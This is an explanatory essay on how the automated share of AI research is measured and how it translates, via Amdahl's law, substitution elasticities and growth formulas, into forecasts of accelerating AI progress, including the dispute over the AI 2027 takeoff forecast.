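# How the Automated Share of AI Research Affects Forecasts of Self-Accelerating AI Progress

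## What does it mean to say that a share of AI research is automated?

The automated share of AI research is the fraction of the work of building better AI systems that AI itself does. This work includes writing training code, running experiments, reading the results, and choosing what to try next. In 2023, people did nearly all of it. By late 2026, the leading companies use AI agents to do a large part of it. These agents are language-model programs that carry out long chains of steps on a computer without a person approving each one.

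Forecasters care about this fraction because AI is both a product of the research and an input to it. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI sooner, progress could accelerate without more researchers or chips. The strength of this effect depends partly on how much of the research AI does. But people measure the automated share in different ways, as a fraction of lines of code, tasks, hours of human work, agent activity, or contribution to progress. For the same researcher's week, these measures can give anything from 20% to 99%.

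### Where progress in AI comes from

A company can get a more capable model by using more computing power for training, the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers to fit very large amounts of data. It can also get more out of the computing power it has, through better algorithms, data and training methods. This second kind of improvement is called software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures it by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If researchers can train a model as good as last year's with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled.

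Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

A company with ten times the training compute and three times the efficiency has thirty times the effective compute. Among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and efficiency in pretraining (the long first stage of training) by a factor of about three, which together make a factor of 12 to 15 a year. These figures are uncertain for recent models, because companies have published little about training compute since 2024, and one estimate for the whole training process puts the efficiency gain at a factor of ten a year. Some evidence also suggests that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, in which case no single efficiency figure is accurate for models of every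 size.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what a model can do, whereas effective compute measures what went into making it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, produces the index by combining 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A single benchmark stops being useful once models score close to full marks. The index avoids this problem by using the scores of models that have taken the same tests to work out which tests are harder, and a model earns a higher index by doing well on the harder ones. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that multiplying training compute by ten adds about 15 points, so the 20-point gap between those two models corresponds to roughly 22 times as much effective compute.

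AI research depends on labour and on experiment compute, which is the computing power researchers use to find out what works. The automated share refers only to the labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, which produce the models it sells. The other 90% was experiment compute.

### What researchers do, and how the loop closes

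Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. Its entry for research computer scientists is too vague to be of help here, since almost anything an AI engineer does could count as developing solutions that involve software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a replacement, a list of more than sixty tasks in six phases:

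- Decide: choosing what to work on, what to continue, and where people and computing power should go.
- Design: turning an idea into a plan for an experiment or a specification for engineers.
- Build: writing code and assembling datasets.
- Run: launching and watching training and evaluation runs, and keeping the hardware and the public service working.
- Analyse: interpreting experiments, studying how models behave, following outside work.
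- Communicate: passing on findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Suppose a researcher suspects that showing a model its training data in a different order would help. Her idea has to pass through six phases before it is of any use. She decides it is worth a week, designs a test on a small model, builds the code and the reordered dataset, runs the test on a few hundred chips and restarts it when it crashes, analyses whether the gain is real or noise, and convinces her colleagues to put the change into the next big model.

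The phases differ greatly in how long they take and how easily AI can do them. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers, all of whom expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. High-level planning looked much harder to automate, and although it took relatively little time, a project's success depended on it. The interviewees were right about which work would be automated first, but most underestimated the pace. Only two expected agents to implement experiments from a plain-language description within five years. By mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its Claude models match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment.

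When AI does some of this work, a gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to further gains, because it makes the next model more capable and that model does more or better research. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of two responses: how much a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability, and how much a 1% gain in capability raises the rate at which new improvements arrive. The automated share affects the second response, which is also the one researchers understand least.

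AI can also contribute to progress without doing any researcher's job. For example, companies train models on text that other models generated, and use models to grade the answers of models in training. Much progress may depend on this, but it is more like supplying a material than doing labour, and counts of the automated share normally leave it out.

### Recursive self-improvement

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for such different things that it is a poor guide to how far automation has gone. As early as 1965, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the vocabulary from Good to the present and found that most terms never caught on beyond the publication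 that coined them.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, distinguishes three current uses of the term "recursive self-improvement". Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback in which models help improve models. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in the Anthropic piece, keep the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and they write that this has not happened yet. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines the term broadly, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which by any reasonable account is already under way. So when one company reports progress "toward" recursive self-improvement and another publishes "indicators" of it, they may be describing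 the same facts. Clark also switches between a "maximalist" version, where AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, where AI companies' productivity speeds up in a compounding way.

The technical literature has a similar problem. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that researchers use words such as "self-refine" and "self-play" for very different goals, from building a model that revises its own answer to building a system that conducts AI research.

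Cunningham and colleagues drop the term and define narrower ones. Research is automatable when AI can improve AI systems at least as much as human researchers can at the same cost, whether or not companies use it to do so. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI can keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Good treated automation and explosion as a single event, but either can happen without the other. A company could automate all of its research and still watch progress slow, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Progress could also speed up for years while people still do an important part of the work. The automated share therefore doesn't measure how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration, even when that share is as high as 70%.

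### A share of what?

Lines of code are the easiest thing to count, but the result depends on which code is included. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, while Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code too. Both figures can be right because they count different code. However, they cover only one part of the Build phase, and lines of code don't measure the amount of research done.

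One could instead take a list of tasks, like Epoch AI's, and count how many AI can do. The answer depends on how finely the list divides the work. Epoch AI sensibly split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times, but another team could merge two items and change the share without any change in what AI can do. The share also depends on who chose the tasks. OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, for example, covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent.

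One way to define the automated share is to take the human hours that each kind of work required at a stated date before AI, and ask what fraction of them people no longer have to spend. This definition comes closest to what a forecaster needs because it translates most directly into a speed-up of research labour. It takes a lot of work to measure, since somebody has to record how researchers spend their time. Owen called such a time study the natural next step in 2024, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) still recommended that companies start tracking it.

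Agent activity can be measured in running time, money, or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026 edition) counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which would make agents about three quarters of the research workforce by time. But an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to any fixed amount of a person's time. An agent can spend all night on an approach that a good researcher would have dropped much sooner. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

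The ideal denominator would be value, meaning how much of the progress would disappear without the AI, but nobody can observe this directly. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed a milestone of this kind, called parity, which Cunningham includes in his survey. A field reaches parity at the first point when taking away the AIs would slow it down more than taking away all the humans. The share of value that AI contributes can differ greatly from the share of hours it automates. One researcher whom Owen interviewed stressed that automating a given share of the hours might matter much more, or much less, than the share suggests.

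Whichever denominator one picks, one must also decide what counts as AI having "done" a task. The Epoch AI list rates each task from 0 to 5. At 1 the AI is an occasional convenience, at 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work, at 3 it does large chunks under close direction, at 4 it completes most of the task from a general request under supervision, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The list acknowledges that these ratings are judgements and quite subjective. Rating tasks individually still shows differences that a single percentage would hide. Ten tasks rated 3 have the same average as five rated 5 and five rated 1, but in the first case a person closely directs every task, while in the second half of the tasks need little or no human involvement.

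### One week, several shares

Suppose a researcher who works 40 hours a week gets an AI system that writes 90% of her code and runs all her experiments. Coding still takes her four hours a week, which she spends directing the system and reviewing what it wrote.

| Activity | Hours before AI | Her hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20 | 4 |
| Running experiments | 8 | 0 |
| Analysis | 6 | 6 |
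| Deciding what to work on | 4 | 4 |
| Communication | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 16 |

The automated share of her work is 90% when measured by lines of code and 60% when measured by baseline hours, since she no longer spends 24 of the original 40 hours. It is 20% when counting only the activities that the AI has taken over completely, because running experiments took 8 of the 40 hours. She now does the same work 2.5 times as fast, in 16 hours instead of 40.

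Suppose the AI now writes ten times as much code as before, but the extra code has little value, such as unused dashboards and scripts that run once. It now writes 900 lines for every 10 of hers instead of 90, so its share by lines rises from 90% to about 99%. She still works 16 hours to get the same useful results, and the shares by baseline hours and by completed handovers stay at 60% and 20%.

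Counting lines can also miss automation. If the AI also took over the four hours of deciding, the baseline share would rise to 70%, but the share by lines would not change. Yet this might be the most consequential handover, for better or worse depending on the AI's judgement.

### Four notions of uplift

Companies and their critics often skip the share and speak of uplift, the factor by which AI raises output. This has the same ambiguity. In April 2026 Anthropic published a figure of four times for the productivity of its staff with Claude Mythos Preview, and Ryan Greenblatt objected that no outsider could tell what it meant. In an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes four things it could have been:

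- Serial labour acceleration. Suppose the company could have every employee work X times as fast at everything, meetings and thinking included, but with no AI help. X is the speed at which it would not care whether it had that or its AI.
- Parallel labour acceleration. Here the company would trade its AI for X times as many employees, with the same mix of skills and knowledge.
- Current work acceleration. If the company had to do last week's work again without AI, it would take X times as long.
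- Fraction of work done by AIs. This is the automated share itself, for instance as a percentage of lines of code.

Greenblatt thinks a tenfold parallel acceleration is worth much less than a tenfold serial one. In much of research, each experiment depends on the result of the one before. A researcher who works ten times as fast gets through her part of that sequence ten times as fast. Nine extra colleagues can explore other ideas alongside her, but they cannot start on step five before someone has finished step four.

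The speedup from automation depends on how much time people spend directing and reviewing the AI, and on how much of the total work the automated task took up. AI doing 90% of the work therefore does not necessarily make everything go ten times as fast. In the invented week, the AI writes 90% of the code, but coding goes only five times as fast because directing and reviewing take four hours. Greenblatt also notes that people spend time building up enough context to tell the AI what to do, and that it is unclear how to count this time. Coding was only half of the original 40-hour week, so automating it alone would cut the week to 24 hours, a speedup of 1.7 times. Handing over the experiments as well raises the speedup to 2.5 times.

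Current work acceleration is the measure that can mislead, because people can answer the question honestly and still be far off. When the AI writes only the useful code, the researcher's answer is 2.5. Once it writes ten times as much code, last week's work includes all the extra code, which would have taken her about 160 hours to write by hand. Redoing the whole week without AI would take her about 200 hours instead of 16, so her honest answer is now between 12 and 13. But her useful output has not changed, so she would still trade the AI for working about 2.5 times as fast.

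The choice of notion mattered to Greenblatt's forecast. He thought a fourfold serial acceleration at Anthropic was very unlikely, and wrote that if he came to believe in one, he would expect the main milestones of research automation years sooner. Anthropic later said the question was about output on the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway. That excludes the extra code, at least for respondents who read the question carefully.

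### The moving denominator

When automation lets researchers finish their old week's work in 16 hours, they use the freed time for more work. This changes the work that people measure the automated share against.

The researcher spends some of the time AI frees on work it cannot do. If she fills her 40 hours again and keeps the parts of her projects in the same proportions as before, she spends 10 hours directing code, 15 on analysis, 10 on deciding and 5 on communication. Deciding has gone from a tenth of her week to a quarter, though each decision takes no longer than before. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. At Anthropic, code review has already become a bottleneck because there is so much more code to review. Chan and colleagues expect human work to shift generally towards checking that AI has designed and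 run experiments correctly. If asked what fraction of her present week AI does for her, the researcher might reasonably say none, because her week no longer includes the automated hours.

The rest of the time goes to work that nobody would have done by hand, as does much of the AI's time. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so counting four years of saved labour in the numerator would overstate what the company gained. Kwa (2026) gives less clearly useful examples from his colleagues at METR, such as building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The group uses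 the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

One can put bounds on how far this distorts the figures. METR (2026) compares three measures: the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it (old tasks), the time it saves on the tasks they do now (new tasks), and the gain in the value of what they produce. If people divide their time sensibly, then

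uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same tasks now take six hours, an uplift of 33%. An engineer who still spends four hours on each kind of work now finishes four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. Counting the old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, while counting the new tasks values the extra pull requests as if the engineer would have spent a full hour on each without AI. Economists face the same problem when they choose between an old and a new shopping basket to measure inflation.

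The gap between the bounds widens when the speed-up is larger. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, METR calculates an uplift of 67% on old tasks, 200% on new tasks and, under one simple assumption about how documents and code combine, 124% in value. The same office can then be correctly described as having a threefold uplift or a less than twofold one, depending on which tasks are counted. The ordering of these measures can even reverse when people misjudge where AI helps them, or use it because they enjoy it.

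Fixing the list of tasks in advance is of limited help, because people also change what they do within each task. METR makes this point about an estimate that Anthropic's chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. The estimate applied an 80% time saving, observed in actual conversations, to a fixed list of occupational tasks. But people bring a chatbot the particular translations or memos it is good at, and the time saved on those need not carry over to other translations and memos. Similarly, OpenAI warned that part of the rise in its agents' success rates during 2026 may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026) reported.

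Tasks on the list can also become unnecessary. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key takeaways, which AI researchers may never need to do if they have other ways of passing information to one another. The automated share of baseline hours would then rise even though no AI had learned to do the task. Hours of human work at a stated date are still the best denominator available for converting a share into a speed, but the date has to be recent enough that people would recognise the working week it describes.

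## How much faster does research labour become at a given share?

A share of baseline hours converts into a speed by simple arithmetic. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast as people did, while the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so

speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that run on many processors. Some parts of a program have to run one step after another, and extra processors don't speed up those parts. Likewise, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s is. AI that does half of the work can at most double the speed, and AI that does 90% can at most multiply it by ten.

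The researcher with the 40-hour week handed over her coding and experiment runs, which took 28 hours, so f is 70%. She still spends four hours directing and reviewing, so s is 28/4 = 7 and her speed is 1/(0.3 + 0.7/7) = 2.5 times what it was. If directing the AI took no time, she would still have 12 hours of other work and her speed would be 3.3. Her total working time has fallen by 60%, including the time she spends on direction, so 1/(1 − 0.6) also gives 2.5. Using 70% in this shorter formula would overstate her speed by a third.

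*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work. It also cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint that people can use extra computing power to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. For METR's engineer, whose AI halves the time for a pull request, Amdahl's law gives the 33% gain on old tasks and Gustafson's law gives the 50% gain on new ones.

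### Moving people to the remaining work

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, AI takes over the work of 90 of them, and every project needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. If the 90 leave, the other ten continue at their old pace and research goes no faster. The tenfold speed-up comes from moving the 90 to the remaining work, so that 100 people do what ten did before.

When coding is automated, a single researcher moves on to analysis as soon as the code is ready. In a company, shifting labour this way only works fully if the former coders are as good at analysis and at choosing experiments as the people already doing that work, and if ten people make ten times as much progress as one. Greenblatt's distinction between serial and parallel labour is a reason to doubt the second condition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a growth model of automated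 AI research, accounts for this with a parameter for duplicated effort, so that doubling the research input less than doubles the rate of progress.

But the assumption of fixed proportions is probably too strict. A team with plenty of AI labour could build and test every variant of an idea instead of taking a week to decide which one to try. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, no amount of one input can make up for a shortage of another, so writing a hundred times as much code would not speed up research without more analysis.

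The case σ = 0.5 is easy to work out by hand, because research output is then the harmonic mean of the output on each task:

research output = 1 / average of (1 / task output)

Before AI, people spread their time evenly across tasks and produce 1 on each, so research output is also 1. AI then automates a fraction f of the tasks and produces an unlimited amount on them, which reduces 1/output to zero for those tasks. People move to the remaining tasks and produce 1/(1 − f) on each, so 1/output is (1 − f) for these. Because the remaining tasks are a fraction (1 − f) of the total, the average of 1/output across all tasks is (1 − f)². Research output is the reciprocal of this average, so it rises to 1/(1 − f)², compared with 1/(1 − f) under Amdahl's law.

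For any σ below one, and for AI that is s times as productive as people on the tasks it takes over, the formula is

speed = [(1 − f) + f × s^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives an equivalent result for a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. There, s is how much more research work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person. When AI labour is unlimited, the term with s disappears and the ceiling is

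maximum speed = (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's ceiling. As σ approaches one, the exponent grows without limit and the ceiling disappears. At σ = 1 the speed is s^f, so enough AI labour on even a tenth of the tasks could in principle produce any speed, although a thousandfold speed-up would require s to be 10³⁰. METR's figure of 124% for the engineer whose pull requests take a fifth of the time is an example of σ = 1. She does half of her work five times as fast, so overall she works √5, or 2.24, times as fast, a gain of 124%. The economist Parker Whitfill contrasts the σ = 1 case with one in which research includes essential tasks that only people can do, which will always be a bottleneck however good AI becomes at the others.

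| Share of work automated | Maximum speed at σ = 0 | Maximum speed at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

At σ = 0.5, moving people and substituting plentiful AI work for scarce human work contribute equal factors to the total effect. With 90% automated, each factor is ten. This also explains why Jones equates Amdahl's law with σ = 0.5, which looks like a contradiction. He averages the speeds of components while holding the effort on each fixed, so he gets only the substitution factor, which is 1/(1 − f) at σ = 0.5.

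The ceiling therefore depends heavily on σ. At 90% automation, it would be 46 with a σ of 0.4 and 316 with a σ of 0.6. Jones argues that σ is well below one in most research. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He also cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. That study looked at differences between the people on research teams, not at machines taking over tasks, so I would treat 0.5 as a reference point rather than a measurement of AI research.

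### How errors in the share grow

The ceilings depend on the fraction of work left to people, so an error in the automated share matters more when the share is high. Suppose a company reports that it has automated 90% of its research, but the figure could be off by five percentage points in either direction. People then do between 5% and 15% of the work. The maximum speed is between 6.7 and 20 at σ = 0, and between 44 and 400 at σ = 0.5. With the same error around a share of 50%, Amdahl's ceiling (σ = 0) would only range from 1.8 to 2.2.

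The share of tasks that only humans can do is more informative than the automated share. Raising the automated share from 98% to 99% halves the human-only share, which doubles the ceiling at σ = 0 and quadruples it at σ = 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also models the human-only share, which shrinks by a fixed percentage with each 1% advance in AI technology.

The remainder is also hard to observe. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay that applies Amdahl's law to knowledge work in general, objects that the published estimates of the human share come from studies of how people currently spend their time and don't measure the minimum that the work requires. Some of the remaining hours may go to work that a company could drop, like the memos in Epoch AI's example, so a ceiling based on present hours can be too low as a forecast even when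 it correctly describes the present.

### What the ceilings leave out

The figures in the table are correct only if the tasks are equal in size, AI does them as well as people, nobody has to check the results, and AI labour is effectively free. None of these conditions is exactly true, and relaxing them can change the figures by more than a factor of ten.

Counting tasks equally can misstate the speedup when some take longer than others. Suppose AI can do 54 of 60 research tasks, or 90%. If the other six take up 30% of the baseline hours, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to about 3.3 times, not the 10 times implied by a 90% share. Weighting each task by its baseline hours solves this.

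The speedup also depends on the quality of AI's work. If people have to redo code that AI wrote, those hours count as human work again. But AI could also do some tasks better than people, and then the ceiling from Amdahl's law no longer applies to progress, because the law assumes that the work to be done stays the same. For example, a researcher who chooses experiments that are twice as informative needs only half as many, so she makes progress twice as fast even if every other step takes as long as before.

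Research labour speeds up less if people have to check the AI's work. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly, but checking it takes people a tenth of the time that work originally took. Research labour then becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3, times as fast, instead of 10 times. At 99% automation, the same rate of checking reduces the speedup from 100 times to 9.2, because nearly all the remaining human work is checking. Jones expects checking to matter most where σ is low, since one bad step can ruin the whole result, so he suggests that AI's ability to verify its own work may be critical.

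**The cost of AI labour.** A company will normally use AI for a task as soon as it is slightly cheaper than a person. If a dollar buys as much work from AI as from people, s is 1 and the speed stays at 1, even when AI does everything. More generally, full automation removes the human bottleneck but leaves the speed at s. In one of Jones's examples, machines do half of the research tasks and account for a third of the spending, which at σ = 0.5 implies they are four times as cost-effective as people. Automating the other half at the same cost advantage would make research only 2.25 times as fast as it was with half the tasks automated.

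AI labour is still far from free for AI companies, because agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The next table replaces unlimited AI labour with AI that is 30 times as productive as people:

| Share of work automated | Speed at σ = 0 | Speed at σ = 0.5 |
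|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 14 |
| 95% | 12 | 20 |
| 99% | 23 | 27 |

Once AI labour is limited, the two values of σ give speeds of 23 and 27 at 99% automation, compared with maximums of 100 and 10,000 when it is unlimited. When people do almost none of the work, the AI's productivity matters much more than how well tasks substitute for one another. At lower shares, substitution matters much more, and making the AI still more productive helps little. Jones works out what a tenfold acceleration would require if σ is 0.5 and machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending. AI would have to take over about half of the remaining human tasks even if its productivity were unlimited. If it took over 60% of them, machine productivity would have to rise about 100-fold, and if it took over 80%, about tenfold.

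Both tables use a single s for all automated work. But companies first automate the tasks that AI does well, so the early tasks are not a random sample. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI and innovation, notes that the evidence on cost savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to verify, such as making a trained model run more efficiently, and less with work that is hard to verify, such as designing new architectures.

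This makes it risky to extrapolate from early successes. Suppose AI does half of the work 50 times as fast as people, and a forecaster assumes it will do the next 40% equally fast. At σ = 0, the speed would then be 8.5. If AI turns out to be only three times as fast on the next 40%, the share is still 90%, but the speed is 4.1.

### Is *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law?

These issues came up in a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how much faster AI software would improve at each of several milestones than with no help from AI. The estimates were 5 times as fast with a "superhuman coder", 25 times with a "superhuman AI researcher", 250 times with a "superintelligent AI researcher", and 2,000 times with artificial superintelligence.

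Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that accelerations this large require AI to speed up nearly every detail of the research. Researchers also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of this work will be harder to automate. In the discussion that followed, he described a forecast of 2,000 times as "pricing to perfection" and gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but little help with the other ten, progress can be at most 100 times as fast, because those ten make up at least 1% of the work.

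The share of work that AI must automate to meet the forecast depends on σ. If we treat the multipliers as speeds of research labour, then at σ = 0 people could do at most 4% of the work at a speed of 25, 0.4% at 250, and 0.05% at 2,000. At σ = 0.5 the limits are 20%, 6% and 2%. The multipliers refer to software progress with limited computing power, so labour would probably have to speed up by more than this. Still, Newman's objection is much weaker if plentiful AI work can make up for some of the missing human work.

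Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection and accepted part of it. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but software progress only about five times as fast, because waiting for experiments, discussing results and deciding what to do next would become the bottlenecks. But they denied that a task taking 10% of researchers' time limits the speed-up to tenfold. They imagined an AI that can't help implement experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but chooses them far better than people do. Better choices alone could more than double the pace. To show that there is room for improvement, they cited their survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers were all of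 median ability.

The point about quality is valid, but I don't think it settles the matter. Newman replied that research involves many different activities, so overall progress isn't simply the product of how well people choose experiments and how fast they carry them out. He also thought AI would be able to implement experiments long before it learned to choose them well. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect implementation to come first, because coding has more data and its results are easier to evaluate. Better choices of experiments therefore do little to raise the ceiling early on, when AI mostly speeds up implementation.

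Ryan Greenblatt's reply was more effective because it addressed what the milestones mean. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job of the best human researchers 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies running as the company has researchers. That job includes whichever task would otherwise be the bottleneck, so no task is left for humans to limit the speedup. In Newman's example, AI that only matched people at the ten difficult activities could still do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. One of the forecast's authors added that such an AI might be worse than people at a few activities at most, and only slightly.

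Newman accepted this and, in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. But the broader definition also makes the milestones harder to reach. Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision, and a company would have to build the first one without one to help. Newman therefore considered raising his estimate of how long it would take to reach the milestones.

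I think Greenblatt is right about the milestones, but his reply doesn't cover the time between them. An AI that can do 95% of the work and is useless at the rest is subject to the ceiling, whatever its successor will be able to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't model which tasks people still do during these periods. Their simulation raises the speed-up smoothly from one milestone's estimate to the next. If the last few tasks are hard to automate, much of the acceleration would come later than in their simulation, when AI takes over those tasks. Newman still had doubts about how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to verify, and about whether such speed-ups are possible at all with a nearly fixed supply of computing power, data and human experts.

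## How much of that speed reaches AI progress?

If a company's researchers work four times as fast, its AI improves less than four times as fast, because the gain is reduced twice. First, researchers need compute to test their ideas, and working faster does not give them more of it. Second, part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which a company can pay for however fast its researchers work.

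In April 2026 Greenblatt put numbers on both steps, in the appendix to the Redwood Research piece about Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure. For software progress he uses

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its level without AI help, and labour means serial labour acceleration. The exponents add up to one, so a company with ten times the labour speed and ten times the experiment compute makes software progress ten times as fast. If labour alone becomes four times as fast, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Each doubling of software progress through labour alone requires labour to become about 3.5 times as fast.

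The next step adds training compute. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so the growth rates of the two add up. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall progress to software and one third to larger training runs, which gives

overall progress = 2/3 × software progress + 1/3

If labour is four times as fast, overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which requires labour to be about 5.3 times as fast.

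Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.3, a fourfold labour speed-up multiplies overall progress by only 1.3, and doubling progress requires a 21-fold speed-up. With 0.7, a fourfold labour speed-up slightly more than doubles overall progress, and a 3.7-fold speed-up is enough to double it.

The two-thirds figure is also a guess, and probably too high. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected imply a software share between about 40% and 62%. At those shares, and with Greenblatt's main exponents, labour would have to be 6 to 10 times as fast to double overall progress.

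Anthropic's estimate was far higher. Its documentation for Mythos Preview put the uplift needed for a doubling of overall progress at roughly ten times what the company observed, or about 40 times if the observed figure was four. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 40-fold serial speed-up makes overall progress 5.4 times as fast. It would produce only a doubling if the labour exponent were about 0.25, a little below the range he considers plausible. He says the AI Futures Project's model requires a speed-up of about eight times for a doubling. He suspects that Anthropic's survey mostly recorded impressions. If so, a survey answer of 40 might correspond to a much smaller serial speed-up, and Anthropic's estimate would be compatible with his.

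### From the automated share to overall progress

The next table carries the maximum labour speeds at σ = 0 through both steps.

| Share of work automated | Labour speed | Software progress | Overall progress | Overall, labour exponent 0.3 | Overall, labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
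| 95% | 20 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 12.6 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 17 |

AI could do half of all research work yet speed up overall progress by less than a third. An outsider could easily miss that speedup amid the normal variation in model releases. The figures in the last row are the least reliable, because Greenblatt endorses his formula only for increases below about 30-fold.

The table also holds experiment compute fixed, which overstates the speed-up if the agents run on chips that would otherwise run experiments. If they take a fifth of those chips, software progress slows by about 10%, because 0.8^0.45 is 0.90. A fourfold labour speed-up then makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast instead of 1.75.

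### Working backwards from a doubling

Outsiders can sometimes observe how fast models improve without knowing how much of the research AI does. Working backward from the speed gives only a very rough estimate of that share. If progress doubles and AI labour is unlimited, the share is 81% at σ = 0 and 57% at σ = 0.5. If AI is instead 30 times as productive as people, the shares are 84% and 69%. With unlimited AI labour, varying the labour exponent between 0.7 and 0.3 widens the range to between 48% and 95%, so doubled progress could mean that AI does about half of the work or nearly all of it.

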